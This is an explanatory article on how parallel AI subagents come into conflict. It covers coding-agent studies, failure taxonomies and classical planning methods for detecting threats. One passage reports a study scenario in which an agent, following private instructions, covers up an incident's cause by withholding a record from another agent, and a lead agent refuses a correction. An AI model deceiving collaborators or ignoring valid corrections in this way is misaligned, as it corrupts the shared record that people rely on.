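# Detecting Conflicting Subgoals Among Parallel AI Subagents

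## How a task is split among subagents and what counts as a conflict

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a file editor or a web search, reads the result and chooses its next step. Many agents can also start other agents. The agent that receives the user's task then acts as an orchestrator (some papers call it the main agent). It splits the task into parts, starts a subagent for each and combines the results. Subagents often run at the same time, so each can do its own part correctly and still undo, contradict or block the work of another, as can happen in concurrent software and large teams.

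A subagent's subgoal is the result it works towards, whether the orchestrator set it or the subagent chose it itself. A subgoal conflict exists when the subgoals of several subagents, or the ways they pursue them, cannot all succeed together.

A task can be split to save time or to keep the main agent's context uncluttered. A model's context is everything it has in front of it when it acts, such as instructions, files it has read and tool results. OpenAI warns in *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, that a main conversation full of test logs and exploration notes can become less reliable over time. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which three subagents took about twelve minutes to do work that would have taken closer to twenty-five in sequence. But Garg puts more weight on what the subagents kept out of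 the orchestrator's context. Separate contexts also keep a subagent from noticing what the other subagents are doing, which is a drawback of splitting the task.

### From brief to merge

The orchestrator writes a brief (a set of instructions) for each subagent, starts the subagents, waits for them to finish and merges their changes into one result. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of three coding agents with and without subagents, describes one such run. Moonshot AI's Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. The orchestrator tried the original program and wrote the code that every command would need, including a reader for sequence files. After 17.5 minutes, it handed 22 commands to 20 subagents in one batch. In each brief, it named the source files to write, described the shared interface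 and told the subagent to compare its output with the original program's. All 20 subagents started within 11 seconds.

The orchestrator never merged the subagents' work because it waited for the whole batch, having assumed that a subagent might run for two hours. By the deadline, two subagents had reported completion and five more had written source files without reporting. The submitted program passed 92 of 440 tests. The run failed because of timing. This account shows no conflict between subgoals, since the briefs gave each subagent its own files and all of them a common interface.

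In Kimi Code, Codex and Claude Code, the orchestrator decides during a task whether to start subagents and what work to give them. In older systems, a developer fixed the roles and workflows beforehand. The three newer systems differ in how they start subagents and wait for them.

Codex launches a subagent from a single assignment, and the call returns immediately. Li and colleagues report that the orchestrator can then keep working on its own share of the code, exchange messages with the subagent and receive results one by one. Subagents can start subagents of their own. In May 2026, OpenAI's setup page, also titled *Subagents*, listed more cautious defaults. Codex started subagents only when the user asked, kept at most six agent threads open, allowed one level of nesting and waited for all requested results before replying. Li and colleagues had turned on Codex's second-version multi-agent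 mode for their runs.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that, for large tasks, Claude Code can write its plan as a JavaScript script, which a separate runtime executes. In the script, `agent()` starts one subagent, `pipeline()` starts one for each item in a list, and `parallel()` runs a set of tasks at the same time and waits for all of them. A run can involve dozens to hundreds of subagents. Their intermediate results stay in the script's variables, and the orchestrator's context receives only the final answer. The orchestrator therefore can't easily notice when two intermediate results disagree, unless the script includes a step that compares them.

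Kimi Code fills in a shared template with a different assignment for each subagent, launches the batch and waits until it can return an ordered report on all of them.

A subagent in any of these systems sees its brief, the results of its own tool calls and whatever files it can open. It does not automatically see what its siblings have read or decided, and often it does not see the user's conversation with the orchestrator. But *Codex CLI Multi-Agent Orchestration v2* (Vaughan, 2026) documents a Codex option that copies the orchestrator's conversation history into the new subagent. A companion guide, *Multi-Agent v2 in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), calls such copying powerful but expensive. Garg had loaded packages of coding and design guidance into the orchestrator and assumed that the subagents would follow them too. They did not, because a subagent gets such guidance only if the orchestrator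 passes it on.

Coding subagents affect one another mainly through files. In a shared workspace, a subagent can discover another subagent's change by reopening the file. If it doesn't, it works from a stale read, a value that another agent has since changed. Giving each subagent its own copy of the files prevents overwriting, and Anthropic suggests this for converting many files in parallel. However, any other disagreements then don't surface until the copies are merged.

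Direct messages between agents are a possible remedy. According to Vaughan, any agent can message any other in the second version of Codex's multi-agent mode. The plain subagents that Osmani describes in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, however, can't message each other and have no shared task list. Even when messaging is available, a subagent will use it only if it identifies information it has that its siblings need.

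### An invented example: the shop

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to speed up the checkout and add discount codes. The orchestrator assigns the checkout to subagent A and the discount codes to subagent B, and each works on its own copy of the program.

Subagent A finds that the checkout repeatedly computes each item's price, so it stores one price per product and reuses it. Its tests confirm that the checkout is faster and that prices are the same as before. Subagent B changes the pricing function so that the price depends on the customer as well as the product. Its tests confirm that a customer with a 20% code pays £40 for a £50 lamp, while everyone else pays £50. Subagent B's copy of the code has no stored prices, so these tests call the new function directly.

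The two subagents have edited different files, so version control combines the changes without reporting a clash. Then a shopper without a code looks at the lamp, and the program stores £50. The next shopper has a code but still pays £50. If the shopper with the code comes first, the program stores £40, and the shop undercharges later shoppers who don't have one.

Both subagents did what their briefs required, and the owner's two wishes are compatible because the program could store the ordinary price and subtract the discount afterwards. The conflict comes from how each subagent chose to carry out its part.

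### Four kinds of conflict

Some subgoals contradict each other once the constraints of the task are taken together with them. Write C for the constraints and G₁, …, Gₙ for the subgoals. Each subgoal is achievable on its own within C, but no possible result satisfies

C ∧ G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ

where ∧ means "and". In the shop, one subagent might have to let people buy without leaving any record of who they are, while another has to limit each code to one use per person. The two contradict each other only if every shopper must use the same checkout. That constraint belongs to the task as a whole, and neither brief need contain it.

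Interference is a conflict between compatible subgoals in which one subagent's actions destroy something that another relies on. Li and colleagues report that while Claude Code was rebuilding a program called clog-cli, two subagents each deleted and recreated the folder `/tmp/t1` for their own test files. The subagent working on JSON output replaced the files of the one working on Markdown, which kept testing against the wrong data without detecting the change. Garg encountered a milder case in which one of four subagents ran `git stash`, a command that sets aside uncommitted changes across a whole project, while the others were writing elsewhere in the same project. Nothing broke, but the command could have removed their edits.

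A university lecture, UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, adapts a test for interference from concurrent programming. Let R be the set of things a subagent reads and W the set of things it writes. Subagents A and B may interfere if

(W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B)) ∪ (W_B ∩ (R_A ∪ W_A)) ≠ ∅

In words, at least one of them writes something that the other reads or writes. Comparing only the written files would not flag a conflict in the shop, because A and B edited different ones. Including reads triggers a warning because A relied on pricing code that B changed, but the test would give the same warning if B had only corrected a comment in that file. According to the lecture, tasks that share a rule that is still changing also depend on each other, even when their files differ.

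Subagents can also need more of a shared resource in total than there is. If subagent i needs rᵢ and the amount available is B, each rᵢ may be no larger than B while r₁ + … + rₙ > B. For example, two features of the shop might need 5 and 4 gigabytes of memory on a server that has 8. The shared resource can also be time. In another run that Li and colleagues studied, Claude Code had to rebuild the log highlighter tailspin. Its subagents investigated ten areas of the program's behaviour, and further subagents criticised the findings, until the deadline cut them off. Each investigation was reasonable on its own, but together they used up the time needed for implementation, and the orchestrator was left with an incomplete program that would not build.

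Finally, subagents can rely on incompatible assumptions that nobody has written down. Subagent A's work is right only if every customer pays the same price for a given product:

price(p, c) = price(p, c′) for every product p and all customers c and c′

Subagent B's task is to make this false. The shop example therefore belongs here, at least as long as the equation isn't written down. If subagent A reported its subgoal as "keep one price per product for all customers", the two subgoals would plainly contradict each other, and someone who read both reports could spot it. Conflicts are hard to detect in large part because a subagent has no particular reason to report a choice that looks obvious from its own context.

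### Cognition's argument against parallel subagents

The best-known warning about unstated assumptions is *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a June 2025 essay by Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes the essay's two principles. One is that developers should share full agent traces, the recorded sequences of messages, tool calls and results, instead of single messages. The other is that "Actions carry implicit decisions" and that conflicts between those decisions cause problems.

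Yan's example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One subagent builds the background and another builds the bird. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl, 2025), a write-up of a later conversation with Yan, describes a background that looks like the world of Super Mario and a bird that seems to belong to a different game. Each subagent has only the orchestrator's instructions and fills in the missing details in its own way.

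Yan accepts that giving both subagents the whole conversation helps with misunderstandings of the task, but argues that subagents working in parallel will still clash over style or which programming interfaces to use, and may write the same code twice. The copied history contains only what the orchestrator decided before the subagents started, and the clashing decisions come later, in contexts the subagents do not share. Yan therefore preferred to run agents one after another, so that each could read what the previous one had done. The history then grows until it no longer fits in the context window, so Cognition trained a separate model to compress it.

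The argument rests on engineering experience and a deliberately simple example, with no measurement of how often such clashes occur. In 2025 Yan cited Claude Code as a system whose designers limited subagents to reading. But since May 2026, when Anthropic published *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, Claude Code has run tens to hundreds of parallel subagents in a session, including for migrations that change hundreds of files.

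Cognition has shifted as well. Its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) introduced a coordinating Devin that assigns parts of a task to other Devins. These run in parallel on separate virtual machines, and the coordinator resolves any conflicts and compiles the results. A month later Yan published a sequel, *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. According to its summary on Cognition's blog, a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works, "where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning only one agent at a time makes changes.

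The two announcements do not fit together perfectly, since managed Devins write in parallel, each on its own machine. They agree if the rule applies within each piece of work and the coordinator keeps the pieces separate enough. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of the sequel, suggests that this separation is still hard. It lists several open problems, including how a subagent can pass on a discovery that should change its siblings' work. So Yan still holds the 2025 premise that parallel agents make implicit choices that can conflict, but now draws a narrower conclusion from it.

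### Duplication, gaps and deliberate divergence

Several other problems, some only apparent, arise when subagents work in parallel. They need different remedies, and a detector that counts them as conflicts will raise many false alarms.

Duplicated work wastes effort but doesn't make any result impossible. Two of Garg's subagents worked on different files in the same part of a program, and each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before starting. But duplication can turn into conflict. In an experiment described in the UT Austin lecture, Anthropic had 16 agents write a C compiler of about 100,000 lines over two weeks. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, and their overlapping fixes conflicted when merged. The experimenters solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and giving each agent different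 remaining files to try, so that the agents hit different bugs.

The division of a task has a gap when part of the work is assigned to no one. Li and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi Code had to reconstruct a software package called verifiers. It assigned five subagents to documentation, utilities, examples and other parts, but none to the core module. One subagent reported that missing classes prevented a full test, and the package passed none of the official tests. Finding this gap requires comparing the subgoals with the original task, because comparing them only with one another would not reveal it.

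Orchestrators also make subagents diverge on purpose. In one run, Codex's orchestrator and a subagent independently built replacements for the environment of the game Halite. The orchestrator then combined the subagent's handling of the map with its own, stronger handling of the communication protocol, and the result passed 292 of 391 tests. Codex without subagents produced a program that did not build. Disagreement can also be planned through code review. According to ZenML's summary, Cognition has a separate agent review Devin's code without seeing the context in which Devin wrote it, and the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, about 58% of them severe. The coding agent and the reviewer may disagree, but the process includes a step in which one agent weighs the objections and decides what to change. A conflict arises when incompatible results are all meant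 to go into the finished product and nobody has planned to choose between them.

Research tasks are a borderline case of conflict. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* contrasts research subagents, which do not alter a shared environment, with instances of Claude that edit the same program and can get in each other's way. Two research subagents may still complete their subgoals and return contradictory findings. The contradiction is useful information if the orchestrator notices it, but it damages the report if the orchestrator simply copies both findings into it.

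### How briefs produce conflicts

A brief always leaves some choices open, and a subagent has to make them to finish its task. Many are harmless because nothing else depends on them. The dangerous ones concern how separately built parts connect. An interface contract is an explicit agreement about those connections. Without one, each subagent decides on its own how its part will connect to the others.

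Li and colleagues found a clear conflict when Kimi Code reconstructed python-fsutil, a package for working with files. Some subagents wrote the program and others wrote its tests, from separate lists of files and without a complete description of the functions they shared. The subagent responsible for file permissions wrote code that returned them as a whole number, but the one writing the tests expected text such as "755". Either format would have worked if both subagents had used it. Other tests assumed different arguments for the functions they called. The first combined test run had nine failures, and the orchestrator had to reconcile the program with the tests.

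Omitting a requirement from a brief is a related fault, though it does not always cause a conflict or even a visible error. In Kimi Code's reconstruction of the package icecream, the orchestrator did not tell the responsible subagent to update the package's list of exported names, and the subagent returned the file unchanged. The result still passed every test.

The UT Austin lecture recommends settling the interface first, then launching in parallel only the tasks that depend on it and not on each other. In its example, one task defines the interface, then the parser, documentation and benchmarks are written in parallel, and tests of the combined program follow. Two tasks that must both decide the same open question about the data should not run in parallel. Kimi Code roughly followed this order in the seqtk run. Codex tends to delegate sooner. Li and colleagues found that its first subagent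 typically started 4% of the way through the run, compared with 22% for Claude Code and 26% for Kimi Code, and that this subagent could begin work before the orchestrator had fully planned the rest.

A contract covers only the points its writer foresaw. In the shop, subagent A would probably not have stored a single price per product if the orchestrator had written in both briefs that a price may depend on the customer. To do that, it would have had to think about discounts while writing a brief about speed.

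## What failure taxonomies record about conflict

A single run like the python-fsutil reconstruction, in which one subagent returned a number where another expected text, can't show how common such clashes are. To find out, researchers collect many traces and sort the failures into a taxonomy, a list of named failure types grouped into categories. Four taxonomies are relevant to parallel subagents, though none was designed to count subgoal conflicts.

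### How researchers build a taxonomy from traces

Researchers usually start with open coding, in which they read traces without a prepared list and write a short description of whatever goes wrong. They merge descriptions that mean the same thing and draw up a codebook that defines each type of failure. Several people then label the same traces independently, and where they disagree, the researchers tighten a definition or drop a type. MAST, the best-known of the four taxonomies, went through codebooks with 18, 17, 17 and finally 14 types. Once the codebook is stable, people or a language model can label the remaining traces.

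Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 traces as containing a conflict, but have only five of those traces in common. They also agree that 85 traces contain none, so pₒ is 0.90. Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The annotators agree on 90% of the traces, yet each marked only half of the conflicts the other found. Raw agreement is therefore a poor guide when failures are rare. Kappa doesn't reveal conflicts that both annotators overlook either, because those traces count as agreement.

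### MAST and the meaning of "misalignment"

Mert Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, in 2025. They developed it on 150 traces, on which expert annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88. They then used a language model to apply it to 1,642 traces from seven systems. In some of these systems, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, agents play fixed roles in a software project. The underlying models, which include GPT-4o and CodeLlama, are now far less capable than the best models.

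MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. In the later version of the paper, which covers more traces, system design issues make up 44.2% of recorded failures, inter-agent misalignment 32.3% and task verification 23.5%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives the older figures of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, which are based on just over 200 traces.

The design category covers agents that disobey the task or their role, repeat steps, lose the conversation history or don't recognise when to stop. The verification category covers stopping too early, checking the result incompletely or not at all, and checking it incorrectly. The six modes under inter-agent misalignment, with their shares of all failures, are:

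- conversation reset (2.2%), in which a dialogue starts again and loses its progress
- failure to ask for clarification (6.8%)
- task derailment (7.4%), in which agents drift away from the task
- information withholding (0.85%)
- ignoring another agent's input (1.9%)
- mismatch between reasoning and action (13.2%), in which an agent reasons its way to one step and takes another

None of these modes requires two agents to have incompatible goals, and the most common one can occur when an agent works alone. Some of the others could involve a conflict. If the subagent adding discount codes to the shop never mentions that prices will now depend on the customer, an annotator might label the failure as withheld information. But the annotator would first have to notice that the other subagent needed that information, and the label would describe the missing message, not the incompatible choices.

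The category's name is easy to misread, especially because AI safety researchers use "misalignment" for a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making agent systems more reliable through redundancy, summarises the category as including "conflicting objectives". It also lists "resource contention" under system design. Neither is among MAST's 14 modes. A reader who relied on this summary would conclude that about a third of multi-agent system failures involve clashing goals, but MAST provides no evidence for that.

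MAST works better for its intended purpose of helping developers find a system's weak points. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with IBM researchers to apply it to ITBench, a benchmark of IT-operations tasks, because developers can't tell from a success rate alone where runs go wrong.

### What subagents cost and gained in three coding agents

MAST's systems mostly predate agents that decide for themselves when to start subagents. Li and colleagues published a study of this newer arrangement in October 2026. They gave 354 programming tasks to Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3), once with subagents enabled and once without, using the same model, prompt and time limit both times. The 2,124 runs cost more than $20,000.

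The tasks came from five benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent fixes one issue in an existing program. In RepoZero, it rebuilds code in another programming language. In NL2Repo, it builds a package from a written description, and in ProgramBench, it recreates a command-line program from its documentation and a working copy. LoopsBench has the longest tasks, which involve a series of development steps that depend on one another. The table gives the percentage of tasks fully solved, first with subagents and then without.

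| Benchmark (tasks) | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100) | 71.0 / 71.0 | 59.0 / 83.0 | 59.0 / 77.0 |
| RepoZero (150) | 40.7 / 40.0 | 26.7 / 42.7 | 38.7 / 37.3 |
| NL2Repo (26) | 57.7 / 34.6 | 65.4 / 57.7 | 46.2 / 57.7 |
| ProgramBench (50) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| LoopsBench (28) | 25.0 / 21.4 | 21.4 / 7.1 | 25.0 / 25.0 |

Of the 354 tasks, Codex solved 146 without subagents and 154 with them, a gain of 2.3 percentage points that could be due to chance. Claude Code dropped from 164 to 122 and Kimi Code from 155 to 136, and both declines are statistically significant. Most of the loss came from the shorter tasks, where there is less work to divide.

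Li and colleagues also measured the average share of tests passed, which gives credit for partial solutions. Averaged over the three agents, using subagents lowered this share by 8.29 points on RepoZero, made almost no difference on NL2Repo, and raised it by 1.24 points on ProgramBench and 4.31 on LoopsBench. The effect improved with the amount of code each benchmark required, but the benchmarks differ in other ways too, so size may not be the whole explanation.

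Subagents consistently increased token use, to 1.41 times the level without them for Claude Code and 3.31 times for Codex. They also increased average running time in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. In the 366 cases where an agent solved a task both with and without subagents, the run with subagents finished sooner in only 102.

Each agent attempted each task only once per setting, so individual results may be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, Codex solved nine tasks only with subagents and another nine only without them. Li and colleagues take such cases as a sign that subagents can extend an agent's abilities, but two runs with identical settings might have differed on about as many tasks. They argue that randomness is unlikely to change the overall trends.

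### The 804 failures

A drop in the pass rate could come from conflict, poor timing or too much delegation. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues annotated all 1,062 runs in which subagents were available. Two annotators drew up a codebook from 50 traces. Three annotators then labelled the cases, with two working independently on each. They read the traces of the orchestrator and every subagent alongside the same agent's run without subagents. Agreement between annotators was 0.77 (kappa), and a senior author settled any remaining disputes.

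They found 804 instances of 28 failure patterns, spread over 650 of the runs. A run could have several labels, and a run that passed every test could still receive one. Problems with shared state and merging accounted for 267 instances (33.2%), poor management of subagents after launch for 233 (29.0%), poor division of the work for 229 (28.5%), and poor handling of context for 75 (9.3%).

The largest category is close to interference. In 213 of its 267 instances, agents wrote to the same or related files without coordinating, and in 120 of those, one agent overwrote a finished deliverable. Some clashes involved the orchestrator and a subagent. While Codex was translating a program called Clipper into Rust, the orchestrator wrote and built the main file, and a subagent then replaced it with a version organised differently. The orchestrator noticed and had to reconcile the two versions, and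 the result passed the official test. Uncoordinated writes account for 62.9% of Codex's failure instances, which is consistent with its orchestrator continuing to code while subagents work.

The other 54 instances in the category concern the shared environment. In the clog-cli run, for example, one subagent replaced another's test files in a temporary folder. Only someone who reads both traces and notices the same path in each would see the problem. In another run, a subagent replaced the system's copy of Git, and later commands in that run used the altered copy.

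The most common single pattern, with 154 instances (19.2%), is a failure in dividing the work. The orchestrator launched so many subagents, or gave them so much to do, that they used up the time or other resources needed for the essential work. This pattern is the closest match to a conflict in which subagents need more of a shared resource than is available, although the cause may be the orchestrator's plan more than any clash between the subagents.

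Missing interface contracts account for only five instances, or 0.6%. One is the python-fsutil mismatch, and how it was found helps explain the low number. One of the two subagents was writing tests, and because an integer never equals a string in Python, those tests failed as soon as the orchestrator ran both parts together. If both subagents had been writing parts of the program, the mismatch might have stayed hidden until a test happened to exercise the connection between them.

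The counts therefore don't establish that uncoordinated writes are more than forty times as common as incompatible assumptions. An annotator can find an overwrite by comparing file paths and times, but finding an incompatible assumption requires understanding what each part of the program takes for granted. Li and colleagues report one kappa value for all the patterns together, and five instances would hardly affect it, so it is little evidence that annotators identified incompatible assumptions reliably.

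Many runs also ended before the subagents' parts were combined, so nobody could tell whether they would have fit together. In 128 instances a subagent stopped before finishing its work, as in the seqtk run.

### Agents with private information

Li and colleagues' subagents all worked for one user and often shared files. By contrast, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each act for a different principal, the person or organisation the agent represents. Each agent runs in a separate container with private documents, tools and instructions, and can reach the others only through messages. The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, with agents built on Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

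The principals' interests conflict in some scenarios, such as contract negotiations, but 374 of the 488 are cooperative. In a cooperative scenario, several agents might hold different documents for the same legal case. Subagents with separate contexts are in a similar position, since they also share an aim but lack one another's information.

The resulting taxonomy has 20 failure modes in four categories: discovery and delegation, grounding and consistency, verification, and conduct and fidelity. Two modes are closest to subgoal conflict. An "inconsistent cross-party record" occurs when two agents file conflicting records that the process requires to match. "Scope distortion" occurs when an agent drops, narrows or broadens a constraint it was given, such as a price ceiling or an approval requirement, while delegating work or filing a result.

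In one simulated security incident, two agents' records both passed validation but gave different origins for the incident. The agent acting as incident commander had private instructions to cover up the cause. It withheld a decisive deployment record from the agent doing the forensic analysis and reported degraded service in a content-delivery network. The forensic agent reported that someone had misused an access token. In a successful negotiation over cloud services, by contrast, the buyer's agent sent the seller's agent the terms it was about to file, including the $7,900 monthly commitment and the 12% discount, so that any difference would come out before it filed.

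Agents sometimes noticed a disagreement without resolving it. In another incident, the lead agent had isolated a machine called vpn-gw-1, but an analyst's evidence pointed to vpn-gw-2. The analyst pointed out the contradiction and asked the lead to isolate the correct machine, but the lead refused. Shekkizhar and colleagues call this "detection without consequence". They also found no case of an agent going back to a source, unprompted, to check another agent's factual claim. If subagents behave the same way, a false assumption in one report can pass into the final result unless the orchestrator or a fixed step in the process checks it.

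Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims about which failures occur but not how often, because software did much of the tagging, people checked the labels that mattered most, and each model ran only in an agent program suited to it. The lead's refusal and the commander's silence also followed from private instructions to conceal something, which an ordinary subagent would not have.

### Agents that debate one answer

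*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a third arrangement, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's responses and try to agree. Of 7,300 attempts at questions in medicine, finance, coding and other fields, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The taxonomy is based on the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. It has six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence.

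Language models did most of the sorting, so Pitre and colleagues tested the taxonomy against human judgement. Annotators described what had gone wrong in 200 failed debates without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they identified fitted one of its detailed labels. This is a stronger check than agreement between annotators who use the same codebook, because it can reveal failures the codebook has no label for, though only if the annotators notice them.

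In 94.9% of the failed debates, agents failed to recover from an error. Many problems began in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. Either the agents settled on a wrong answer too early, or a correct minority gave up its answer. Using seven agents instead of three did not significantly reduce failures, but giving agents search cut the failure rate on two question sets from 74.6% to 36.4%.

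Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that reached the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Persistent wrong framing, in which the group keeps misunderstanding the question, appeared in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Without such a comparison, a count of errors in failed runs is weak evidence of which errors cause failure.

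Debating agents must choose one answer, so their disagreement is visible and often useful, and they typically fail by giving it up too soon. Subagents working on separate parts of a task, however, may never discover that they disagree. The debates used open-weight models, some of them small, which limits how far the percentages apply to current coding agents.

### How the categories match the four kinds of conflict

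The table shows which labels in the four taxonomies match each of the four kinds of subgoal conflict. A match means only that a conflict of that kind could receive the label, because each label also covers failures that involve no conflict.

| Kind of conflict | MAST | Li and colleagues | Shekkizhar and colleagues | Pitre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory subgoals | No category | No category | No failure mode; opposed interests are part of some scenarios | No category; all agents have the same question |
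| Interference | No category | Shared state and merging | No category; agents have separate files | No category |
| Too little of a shared resource | No category | Division of work, through exhausted budgets | No category | No category |
| Incompatible assumptions | Inter-agent misalignment, through withheld information or failure to ask | Handling of context, through missing interface contracts and incomplete briefs | Grounding and consistency, through inconsistent records; discovery and delegation, through scope distortion | Communication or coordination, if agents interpret the question differently |
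| Mainly other failures | System design; task verification | Management after launch | Verification; conduct and fidelity | Reasoning; consensus; recovery; tools and evidence |

Much of the pattern follows from how each team set up its systems. Shekkizhar and colleagues could not have recorded one agent overwriting another's files, because their agents had no access to each other's files. Li and colleagues, the only team with a category for interference, were also the only team to study subagents that build separate parts of one product in a shared workspace.

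No taxonomy has a category for subgoals that contradict each other. Such conflicts may be rare in these tasks, since most have a single coherent goal and the coding benchmarks include a reference solution that shows the goal is achievable. The conflicts may also be recorded under another name. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) groups the failures reported in 27 papers into six clusters. The closest parallel falls under planning, where an agent meets each constraint separately but not all of them together. In a 2024 test of travel planning, GPT-4, working alone, produced a plan that met every constraint only 0.6% of the time, though it did far better on individual constraints. Only two of the 27 papers deal mainly with coordination between agents.

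An annotator can only label a failure that leaves a visible symptom, so the empty cells do not show that a kind of conflict is absent. In the shop, the wrong price appears only when two shoppers with different discounts look at the same product in turn, and the run looks like a success unless a test includes that sequence. An annotator who read both traces closely might connect the stored price with the new pricing rule, but the results would give them no reason to look. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* treats silent failures as a separate class from MAST's, so a system's total failure rate has to include both.

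Li and colleagues found no failure pattern in 412 of their 1,062 runs. Some of those runs may contain conflicts of this kind, but their data are not enough to determine how many. To estimate how many conflicts annotators miss, researchers would have to plant known conflicts in a set of runs and count how many the annotators find.

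## Checking subgoals before the work starts

Annotators look for conflicts after a run has ended, but an orchestrator could look for them before it starts any subagents if it knew what each subagent's work would need and change. Since the 1970s, researchers in automated planning have written programs that find conflicts by comparing these needs and changes. Those programs rely on descriptions written by a person in a formal language, whereas an orchestrator usually has only prose briefs.

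### Threats between plans

In classical planning, a program receives a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions, and searches for a series of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it begins, and effects, which are the conditions it makes true or false. The program assumes that an action changes nothing else.

Tate pointed out in *Interacting Goals and Their Use* (1975) that planners of the time could not solve some problems whose goals interact. A standard example uses toy blocks. Block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goals are to have A on B and B on C. If a planner starts by putting A on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B. If it starts by putting B on C, A ends up under both. The goals are compatible, but the planner has to mix the steps for the two: move C to the table,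 put B on C, then put A on B.

Planners describe such trouble as a threat. Suppose action S makes a condition p true and action T needs p later. Action X threatens the plan if it makes p false and nothing rules out the order

S < X < T

where < means "happens before".

Earl Sacerdoti's planner NOAH, from the mid-1970s, searched for threats with procedures called critics. NOAH began with a rough plan whose parts had no fixed order and replaced each part with more detailed steps. After every round, the critics examined the whole plan. One critic compared the effects of each step with the conditions that other steps needed, and set an order wherever a step could destroy a condition too early. In Sacerdoti's example, someone has to paint a ladder and a ceiling. Painting the ladder first would leave it too wet to climb, so the critic put the ceiling first. Other critics removed redundant steps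 and made the plan reuse objects it already contained.

The simplest way to remove a threat is to change the order, so that X comes before S or after T. A planner can also add a step that makes p true again before T, or have X act on something else, such as a second ladder. If none of these works, it can look for another way to do what X or T does.

### The check applied to the shop

In the shop, subagent A stores one price per product and subagent B makes prices depend on the customer. Let U be the condition that all customers pay the same price for a given product. A's design needs U, and B's work has the effect ¬U ("not U"), so B's work threatens A's.

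If B's change goes in first, U is already false when A's arrives, and A's design lacks its precondition. If A's goes in first, B's change destroys U while the checkout is still reusing stored prices. The painter needs a dry ladder only until the ceiling is finished, but the stored prices need U for as long as the shop is open. B's change is therefore never safe, however long it waits. The finished shop would have to satisfy

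U ∧ ¬U

which is impossible. Making U true again would cancel the discounts, and working on separate copies only delays the clash until the merge. The remaining option is to replace A's design with one that stores the ordinary price and subtracts the discount afterwards. This design needs the ordinary price to be the same for everyone, and B's work doesn't alter that.

Running the subagents one after the other, as Yan preferred in 2025, could still help, because A might read B's new pricing function and choose a design that fits it. Running them in sequence would not help if both designs were already finished.

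### Summarising a plan before its details exist

Comparing individual actions requires working out every plan in full first, but an orchestrator knows only roughly what each subagent will do and leaves the details to the subagent. In 1979 Daniel Corkill built a version of the NOAH planner for several agents. *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination* (Clement, Durfee and Barrett, 2007) says Corkill recognised that some needs and effects of a plan are the same however an agent carries it out, so a planner can use them to find conflicts early. Later choices could still create conflicts and force the agents to start again.

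In *Theory for Coordinating Concurrent Hierarchical Planning Agents Using Summary Information* (1999), Clement and Durfee proposed reducing such backtracking by attaching a summary to each abstract plan. The summary covers every condition that must or may apply once an agent fills in the details. The 2007 paper develops the method using a factory example.

The factory's production manager has to make a part called H. This takes two stages: making part G from parts A and B on either machine M1 or machine M2, and then turning G into H on M2. A facilities manager has to service both machines, which nobody can use in the meantime. An inventory manager has to move other parts around. All three share two transport vehicles. A program summarises each manager's plan from the bottom up:

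1. It starts from the basic actions, for which a person has listed what must hold at the start, what must hold throughout, and what each action changes.
2. It groups these actions into larger plans. Some plans require all their parts, while others offer a choice between several options.
3. It removes needs that a plan meets by itself. Making H requires G, but the same plan produces G, so no other manager has to supply it.
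4. It labels each remaining condition "must" if the condition applies whichever options the manager picks, and "may" if it depends on the choice. Part A is a "must" for the production manager. Machine M1 is a "may", because M2 can also make G.
5. It notes when the condition applies: at the start, at the end, throughout, or at some point in between.
6. It repeats the process one level up until it has a summary of the whole plan.

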